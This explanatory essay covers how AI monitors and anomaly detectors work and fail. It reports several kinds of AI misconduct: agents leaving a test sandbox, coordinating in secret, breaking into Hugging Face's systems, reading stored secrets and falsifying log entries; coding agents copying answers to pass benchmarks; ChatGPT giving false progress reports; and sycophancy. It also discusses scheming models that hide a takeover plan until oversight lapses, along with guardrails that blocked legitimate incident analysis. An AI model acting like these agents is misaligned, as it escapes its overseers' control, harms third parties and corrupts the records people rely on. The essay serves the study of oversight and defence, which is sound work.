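A detector that learns from a trusted set will treat everything in it as normal, including any bad examples. ARC proposes estimating the largest share of the set that could be bad, and refusing to rely on any explanation that applies to only that share of the examples or less.

Suppose the diamond stays on camera in the trusted set for four reasons: a locked door in 70% of cases, a guard in 29%, a barking dog in 0.6%, and tampering in 0.4%. The builders don't know about the tampering, but they believe that bad cases make up at most 0.5% of the set. The monitor therefore considers every group of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of it. One such group is the door, the guard and the dog, which together cover 99.6%. If only tampering keeps the diamond on camera in a new case, this group can't explain it, and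 the monitor raises an alarm. If only the dog does, there is no alarm, because groups without the dog cover at most 99.4% and the monitor doesn't consider them.

The result depends on the builders' estimate of how many cases are bad. If they allow for 1%, the monitor also flags the dog. If they allow for only 0.3%, every qualifying group must include tampering, so the monitor accepts tampering as normal.

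To test contamination directly, Lyons Keenan and colleagues put images with the backdoor trigger into the trusted set for an image classifier and measured how well functional attribution still found that backdoor. With the simplest version of the score, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when 1% of the trusted set was contaminated, and to 0.931 at 5%. With another version, it fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with a different backdoor made almost no difference.

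So a few bad examples do limited damage, but both approaches depend on the failure being rare. They wouldn't help with something like the long landings with the nose held up, which were common enough to look normal. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that anyone can collect a trusted set both varied enough to be useful and free of misbehaviour. A secretly hostile model might already have been doing small, invisible damage when people recorded its "good" behaviour.

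### Harmless things that are also new

Suppose a meteor is heading for Earth and an AI system invents a way to deflect it. The system is doing something it has never done before, but it would be a disaster if a monitor stopped it.

Mark Xu of ARC discussed this example in an interview with Filan (2023) and answered, in part, that new situations often don't require new processing. A model that has learned to add can use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has ever seen. Xu admits that this won't cover every case, since a new kind of defence may well involve new reasoning.

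ARC therefore proposes to check only whether the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. How the system kept it there shouldn't matter. To separate these two questions, ARC adds a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond.

Suppose the camera and the plate each report a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If they were independent, both would report one in 25% of cases. Instead, both do so in 50%, because the diamond's presence affects both sensors. This is still true under a new kind of defence, since the camera can still record the diamond and the plate can still weigh it. A robber has to fool each sensor separately, so the sensors agree for a different reason, and the monitor should flag that.

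Matolcsi suspects that false alarms would still be common, perhaps whenever a robber used an unfamiliar drill. One version of the proposal removes parts of the AI system's plan and checks whether the sensors then contradict each other, as they would if only half the tampering happened. But if a robber attacks both sensors and the system honestly defends them, removing half of its defence would also make the sensors disagree, so the monitor would flag an honest plan. According to Matolcsi, ARC has no solution to this yet.

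The experiments offer some evidence that detectors can flag inputs that are unusual but harmless. EleutherAI found that hard questions about city populations produced noticeably different activations in Mistral from easy ones, even when the model answered correctly. A threshold set to flag 1% of Alice's easy questions might therefore flag far more of her hard ones. The AUROC doesn't reveal this, because it compares Alice's hard questions only with Bob's. Functional attribution also separated photographs of house numbers from photographs of the animals and vehicles its classifier was trained to recognize, though nothing was wrong with the house-number photographs.

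ARC's fallback is to accept some of these alarms and have people examine the flagged cases. That is reasonable when the work can wait for a review, but the meteor case leaves no time for one.

### New failures that use old mechanisms

Filan raised the opposite problem with Xu. Suppose a model checks the date every day and behaves well until day 50, when it plans to seize power. If training stops on day 40, the trusted set contains only good behaviour, but the model runs the same date check each time.

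Xu replied that a full explanation of the good behaviour must include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer holds and the monitor can raise an alarm without having to predict what the model will do next.

But the same rule would also flag a harmless model trained before 2024 the first time it encountered that year. Xu's answer works best when new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Something that never happens in a million trusted cases probably happens in only about one in a million new ones, and more data can make such alarms rarer. But many different rare but harmless events could together cause frequent alarms, and the estimate fails once the world changes and new cases no longer resemble the trusted ones.

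Matolcsi's deeper objection is that a scheming model may have a single reason for everything it does, which is to gain power in the long run. Such a model would behave well until it could safely betray people, and it would betray them for the same reason it had behaved well.

Christiano had anticipated a case like this and hoped that a more detailed explanation would distinguish the two kinds of behavior, even if both involve the same parts of the network. When the model is cooperating, its answers depend on what it represents as true, but when it acts against people, its answers depend on what its goals require people to believe.

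Nobody has shown that a detector can make this distinction. In the quirky models, Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the activations for the two groups of names largely overlapped. For instance, the models had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob on sentiment, but most detectors failed to identify when the models were doing so.

By June 2026, ARC had put mechanistic anomaly detection "mostly on the back burner" while it worked on explaining why models perform well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's overview, lists the idea as an optional part of the group's plan. According to the overview, many colleagues remain optimistic about it, but nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

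## Searching ChatGPT conversations for faults nobody listed

People often react when a chatbot fails them, even if they can't say what went wrong. Their reactions can lead a developer to the failure, much as complaints about smelly well water led investigators to the leak in Upper Makefield. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such reactions to search ChatGPT conversations for failures its tests didn't cover.

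### From a worsening mood to a diagnosis

The search uses past conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It has four steps:

1. A reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought before it answers, picks out conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. The same kind of model then acts as a judge. It considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused the change, explains the problem and quotes evidence.
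3. The judge scores the problem's severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe).
4. Models cluster the diagnoses and summarise each cluster, which shows which problems recur.

In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work in the background. The user waited for hours, asked it to hurry, and asked where the work was. ChatGPT then contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do the work. The judge inferred from the contradictions that the promises were false.

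Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant deleting only the cells in some columns or deleting entire rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which, and wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, with no backup. The user ran it and reported, with surprise and annoyance, that all the data was gone.

A guard model would need training examples of something like "destroys a spreadsheet" to catch this. OpenAI asks its judge the same open question about every conversation, whether ChatGPT caused the user's unhappiness and how. The judge answers in free text, so it can describe a fault that nobody has listed. It still needs a general idea of good behaviour from its training.

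The user's reply also gives the judge evidence that wasn't in the macro. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three AI judges to find unsupported claims, with and without the source text. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Having the source made more difference than the choice of judge, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Kumar and colleagues didn't test user reactions, but the macro poses a similar problem because the proof that it was wrong was in the user's spreadsheet.

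### How much "twice as likely" can find

Sheahan found that conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This makes mood a useful place to start looking, but most violations probably occur elsewhere. If s is the share of all conversations in which the mood worsens, and violations are twice as common in these as in the rest, then:

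share of violating conversations that the mood filter picks out = 2s ÷ (1 + s)

If the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, the filter picks out only 9.5% of the violating ones. It would pick out half only if the mood worsened in a third of all conversations. The judge can't diagnose the conversations the filter misses, however accurate it is. Sheahan presents the mood only as a way to "anchor the search", so these misses are a reason to run other monitors as well.

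The judges also recovered known differences between models without a list of what to look for, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o but less likely to make untrue statements. This shows that the judges detect real problems, but it is weak evidence that they can find unknown ones. Most of Sheahan's published examples break a general rule OpenAI had already written, such as the rule to be honest. Perhaps the closest to a new fault is a conversation in which ChatGPT asked permission to continue in eight consecutive turns instead of taking the obvious next step. Each question was harmless, but together they annoyed the user. Sheahan considers this a borderline violation.

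To compare judges, Sheahan built an offline test set from real conversations and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had written the answers, and human experts labelled how serious the problems were. GPT-5 judged better than o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, and o3 judged better than the still older o1. GPT-5's severity scores were closest to the experts' labels, and it also had the highest F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

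F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Bad behaviour was more common in the test set than in real traffic, which raises precision for the same reason that rare attacks lower it in network security. A judge with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% has an F1 of 0.86 if half the conversations are bad, but only 0.24 if 1% are.

Sheahan shows the F1 scores only in a chart and doesn't report the size of the test set, the number of false alarms on real traffic, how often users' moods worsen, or how common violations are in ordinary conversations. The post therefore supports the ranking of the three judges much better than any estimate of how well GPT-5 would do in practice.

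### Clio: grouping conversations before judging them

OpenAI's judge diagnoses each conversation first, and the clustering comes afterwards. Anthropic had earlier built a system that works in the opposite order. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it groups conversations and leaves people to decide which groups look suspicious:

1. Clio extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its language, its length and a short summary of its topic.
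2. It converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing down to specific tasks.
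5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by other attributes, such as how often safety classifiers flagged the conversations.

In one large group, many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that checks conversations one at a time had nothing to flag. Staff investigated, found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another group, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.

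Anthropic also used Clio to look for gaps in its classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71 but differed widely for some groups. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a group of "unconstrained" role-play conversations. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The team treated the model's ratings as correct, so any failure that both the model and the classifiers overlooked would not show up.

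Clio was particularly useful when staff expected surprises, such as after Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024. Staff also used it in the months before that year's US elections, but most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's rules already banned.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it identifies only patterns across many conversations. OpenAI's approach is better suited to such cases, since its judge examines conversations individually. But if the judge misses a fault, it produces no diagnosis to cluster, even if the same fault appears in thousands of conversations.

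### Comparing groups of agents

Clio can produce thousands of groups, and analysts still have to choose which ones to examine. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, help reviewers choose by comparing AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as running commands. A language model summarises each action in general terms, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights the areas where one group of agents is unusually active:

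difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

Suppose 6% of one model's actions search a project's history, compared with 0%, 1% and 2% for three other models. If we use these shares as a simple substitute for density, the first model is five percentage points above the average of the others. A person then reads a few of the highlighted actions and decides whether they are a problem.

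A detector trained on the first model's own records would classify these searches as normal, just as flight-data methods miss a mistake that enough pilots make. Comparing the first model with others avoids this problem as long as the others behave differently.

Zhong and colleagues used the tool on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a software project. The tool highlighted a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 found the original code in the project's history and copied it. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

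The researchers also tested the tool on two sets of agent records that contained known forms of cheating. The table shows roughly how many actions a reviewer would have to read to find the first confirmed case.

| Test | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, which sets unsolvable coding tasks | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix software faults | 3 | 29 |

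Commit0's maintainers had not known about the loophole, but agents had already copied answers from project histories on SWE-bench. When Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model labelled it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they gave it a report on the issue. An AI judge can therefore miss a kind of failure that people already know about.

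The researchers then added six examples of cheating to the instructions for several AI judges. This raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC from 0.619 to 0.684 but lowered the AUROC of a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.967 to 0.926. They suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus too narrowly on particular tricks.

Hodoscope works less well when every group misbehaves equally often, and a failure that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster. Docent, released in 2025 by the AI research organisation Transluce, instead searches agents' records for behaviour that a user describes. Zhong and colleagues say that investigators must therefore already have something in mind, although Transluce's documentation suggests questions as broad as why an agent fails at a task. Users can then turn the answer into precise instructions for a judge, which measures how common the behaviour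 is. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) presents a method that finds unknown kinds of error in chatbot conversations and uses a language model to define each one.

### Auditing without a user's reaction

OpenAI has also tried an open-ended search that doesn't depend on anyone's mood. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take past conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next answer. An automated audit then searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.

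In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. A user who got the right number would have had no reason to complain, so a search based on users' mood would probably have missed this.

The researchers later audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They had set a detection limit of about 0.003% of conversations. A failure that common would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%.

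But this calculation assumes that the audit finds every new kind of failure that appears at least 10 times. If the auditing model classifies a behaviour as acceptable, that behaviour could appear 1,000 times without being reported. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that calculator hacking, one fairly common behaviour, is limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. They also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

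### When nobody complains

Flattery is hard for OpenAI's mood-based search to detect because people often enjoy it. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received many emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes these emails as one of the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some users. In April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o even more eager to please, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively.

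*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied related harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers used Clio, but looked for harms they had defined in advance. In 0.076% of conversations, Claude created a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion about a government plot.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, and those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, which they often said they regretted. User reactions can therefore reveal advice that has already backfired, but are much less likely to reveal a delusion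 that the user still believes.

Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed. This is only a partial answer, because the judges still look for a cause only after the user's mood worsens for some reason.

The same difficulty arises when the harm falls on someone else. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped a user with increasingly harsh tactics for making a girl cry. The search picked out the conversation because the user became anxious about getting a reply from her. Another user asked ChatGPT to polish messages begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The model took the pleas as signs of the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". The search might have missed a scammer who wrote calmer messages.

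An agent that works without a user produces no user reactions, and OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents in other ways, as the next section describes. Ordinary chats are also a poor guide to how agents fail. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer models answer prompts from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, and used the results to predict failure rates in real use. Their prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most closely connected with agents than for the others. Hodoscope is better suited to finding agent failures because it compares what agents do and needs no user.

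### A judge with the same blind spots

If a chatbot makes a mistake because it learned something false, a judge model that learned the same thing will miss the mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this when models graded other models' answers to test questions. The judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, so they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 as a judge, some of the answers were GPT-5's own, so it was even more likely to share their mistakes.

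Based on the results for o1, o3 and GPT-5, Sheahan expects detection to keep improving as models become more capable. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Both could be right if a better judge misses fewer failures overall, while a larger share of those it misses are ones the chatbot can't recognise either. Sheahan checked the judges against human experts, so GPT-5's higher score is good evidence that it makes fewer mistakes, but the experts could label only the failures they recognised themselves.

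Adding a second AI judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of failures will get past both, but if they make the same mistakes, 20% will. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated, even when the researchers used each company's higher-tier models.

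Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies by asking GPT-5.4 whether each answer contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of faults. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favored other OpenAI models. When they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, the ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.97. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias.

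Their ranking also agreed closely with results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool, on the 11 models both covered. This is stronger evidence against a bias towards OpenAI's models. The judges could still be missing some failures, since a failure that every judge overlooks would not change the rankings.

User reactions come from outside the model, so they offer some protection against blind spots that a judge shares with ChatGPT. A judge might have made the same assumption as ChatGPT about which data to delete, but the user could see that the rows were gone.

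## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: which alerts fired and how they were read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated with one another without permission, left their test environment, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised alerts about agents in the same kind of test two weeks earlier and again six days earlier. Staff investigated both times, but the tests continued.

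### What OpenAI was monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, the work its staff give to coding agents. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. According to OpenAI, the monitor had flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, and others they hadn't.

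Employees notice only some failures, though, so matching their reports is a fairly easy test for a monitor. A failure that both the employees and the monitor missed would not count against the monitor, just as a leak that nobody notices never enters PHMSA's records.

The 99.9% figure also left out most research. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that it had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on coding rather than on research workloads. If coding were half of its agents' traffic, monitoring 99.9% of coding traffic would cover just under 50% of the total. The agents that entered Hugging Face ran in OpenAI's research environment, where they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software security flaws.

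The March monitor might have been too slow even with full coverage. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor reviewed agents' work after each session ended, and some ExploitGym agents could run for many days.

OpenAI had recorded the evidence it needed, but its monitor wasn't reading the transcripts that contained it, so detection failed at the first of the four points, observation. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied about 1,300 of these transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents often reacted with excitement when they found they could communicate. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared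 message board". Agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical.

OpenAI later found warnings in its training records too. During one training run that contributed to the main model behind the intrusion, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of the computer system, and their unauthorised communication became more serious.

### Six signals in eight weeks

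Other signals did reach OpenAI's staff. This table follows the chronology in OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who saw it | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Not reported |
| June 27 | Alert about unusual network activity | On-call responders | ExploitGym agents were responsible, but the run need not stop |
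| July 5 | Alert after an internal service failed | Incident responders | Agents had taken control of the service, which needed repair |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI staff | The attack might have affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Incident responders | ExploitGym agents were responsible, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
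| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI responders and Hugging Face | Both companies were investigating the same incident |

The June 27 alert was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

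OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One likely reason is that agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so staff would expect signs of an attack while it runs. The same alert from a payroll system would probably have caused more concern. This is an example of Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap, because the alert showed that the activity was unusual, but people still had to judge whether it was harmful.

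On July 5 responders took the matter more seriously. They found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal service, so OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It also reported a flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

OpenAI had fixed the software, but agents capable of finding one flaw could look for another. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had come across it in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or how much the agents' communication mattered.

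In May, June and early July, detection failed at the fourth point, where people receive a warning but misread it or don't pass it on. A kind of closed-world assumption may have contributed. OpenAI writes that new agent behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Responders seem to have used the categories they had, treating the first alert as normal behaviour for a hacking test and the second as a software flaw. Neither category covered agents working together to get around their test.

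*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) describes the intrusion as a familiar kind of security failure. OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but let them all reach a shared component with network access. The alerts partly support this view, since tools that look for ordinary signs of intrusion detected the agents even though nobody had listed this kind of failure. The old rule for Zeus similarly caught a different infection because that infection left familiar traces.

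### How OpenAI learned of the intrusion

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. OpenAI's report mentions no alert between July 5 and July 19. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent trying to reach the internet, but the report doesn't mention that the block warned anyone, and the agent then found another way out. These misses happened at the first or second point, depending on whether any tool recorded a signal too weak to raise an alarm.

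On July 5, OpenAI found its own agents in control of an internal service during a security test. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it described an autonomous system that seemed to be built on tools for security research. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The connection was much harder to see at the time, because Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible and someone else could have built such a system.

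The alert that finally led OpenAI to the answer was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some were credentials for the sensors of the OpenAI cybersecurity monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but an agent that can control a monitor's sensors might be able to stop the monitor from detecting attacks.

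The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server.

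OpenAI therefore learned of the intrusion partly by luck, nine days after it began. If the agents had stopped on July 13, there would have been no July 19 alert to investigate. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. This criticism is fair for the intrusion itself, but the earlier alerts show that better monitoring alone might not have been enough.

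### Hugging Face's own alerts

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an anomaly-detection system that uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in security data. Several signals together revealed the attack, much as in risk-based alerting.

According to OpenAI's chronology, agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face wrote the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the agents were probably inside for about two days before Hugging Face detected them.

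Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to a summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get the high priority they deserved, so nobody connected them while the attack was under way. This fits the earlier account if the system combined the signals only at a late stage.

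Hugging Face's tools detected the attack but ranked it too low for an urgent response. The company has since improved its detection and changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The faster paging will help only if the system also ranks signals like these as severe. All three of OpenAI's alerts also came at weekends, though nothing in its report suggests that this affected the response.

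The investigation ran into a different kind of false alarm when the safety guardrails of commercial language models blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. A log of an attack contains the same commands as the attack itself, so the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed the events in hours instead of days.

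### Would OpenAI's new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to research. It says the current system would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" if it had been running in July.

There are good reasons to believe this. The agents discussed their plans openly, and the monitor would have had many chances to notice. Agents set up a new message board on July 8, about two and a half days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, over 50 agents had found it within a few hours of the first message. Suppose the monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each of 50 agents, and these chances were independent. The chance of flagging at least one would be:

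1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

But the chances are unlikely to be independent. If a monitor treats one agent's messages to another as acceptable teamwork, it will probably treat the other agents' messages the same way.

OpenAI also made the claim after it knew what had happened. In its reviews of past transcripts, it improved recall on this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". If the present monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI was testing it on a failure that had been used to improve it. That is much easier than catching a failure nobody expected, as the guard models' results in the MOOD benchmark showed. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had the same weakness, because Uber had changed the software in response to that crash. A monitor that passes such a test could still miss the next unfamiliar failure, although failing the test would show that it needs more work.

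The claim also doesn't cover false alarms. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym experiments. If 20,000 runs were harmless and the monitor had a false-positive rate of 1%, it would page staff with 200 false alerts, which would take 100 hours to check at 30 minutes each. A monitor could catch the July incident just because its threshold was very low, but staff might soon stop taking its alerts seriously.

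Some agents also tried to falsify records that a monitor might read. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. The two reports may be referring to different logs. All the false entries Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents' preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. The agents also seemed uninterested in disguising their chains of thought, which supports using a monitor that reads them. But the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler tampering.

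Even if OpenAI's claim is correct, a warning of just over a day is shorter than those it had already received. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the intrusion, and the July 5 alert came six days before. Another page would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently than they did to those alerts.

OpenAI makes similar claims about the safeguards in its products. It says its cybersecurity classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. But ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged agents that were following instructions too. Another safeguard, auto-review, has a second model check actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested. This result is more useful evidence, though OpenAI doesn't report how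 many transcripts it tested or how often auto-review flags harmless work.

### OpenAI's case and its planned changes

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that depended on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible test questions and agents that rarely gave up. It had a reason to run the test without some of its usual safeguards, since classifiers that block hacking would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads transcripts and alerts staff, because such a monitor doesn't block the agents' work or affect the test. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

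OpenAI's most promising change may be a new rule for responders. OpenAI expects safety, security and research staff who receive a page to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the page is a false positive. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the company is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

This rule might have changed the outcome on June 27. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they would have had to pause the run unless "false positive" also covers real activity that seems harmless. The definition matters because almost any activity can seem normal in a hacking test.

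OpenAI also plans to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can pause a test. This could prevent a repeat of early July, when leaders did not know what other staff had already seen.

To reduce failures of observation, OpenAI aims to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to every workload where a model can use tools. It is also adding more sensors, as well as alerts for attempts to get around network restrictions, whether or not they succeed. Had those alerts been in place on July 9, the attempt that OpenAI's controls blocked that day should have triggered one.

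Another addition is a set of tripwires based on deception, typically fake passwords that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. They can reveal unfamiliar kinds of failure because their builders don't have to predict why an agent would misbehave, and they should rarely cause false alarms. But they can't detect an agent that never touches them.

OpenAI's findings also suggest that monitors should look first at long runs on unsolved tasks. The 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer. An unsolved task is only a clue, like a user's worsening mood in ChatGPT, and would not help a monitor find agents that misbehave on easy tasks.

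### What the outside investigators could check

Nearly all the evidence about OpenAI's alerts comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, but the agreed scope of their work excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned changes. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their work supports the claim that the agents' reasoning was revealing, but it can't confirm how staff responded to the alerts or whether the new monitor would have caught the agents.

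The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data reviewed came from July 7 or later. The review therefore left out the May observation, the July 19 alert, and most of the activity behind the two alerts in between.

The investigators could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also couldn't question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and removed some details about how that model was trained and used. The investigators say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

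They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between July 7 and 13. But most transcripts are missing some of the agent's activity, partly because of technical resets.

### AI analysts that adopted the agents' viewpoint

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

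Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reviewing. They worry that their account is therefore too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, or exaggerates how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The analysts also made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and their output ran to well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check properly in six days.

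The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by the analysts, but they aren't confident they would have detected any. Changing the instructions improved the results somewhat. The investigators believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but it would have been impossible to read everything by hand in the time available.

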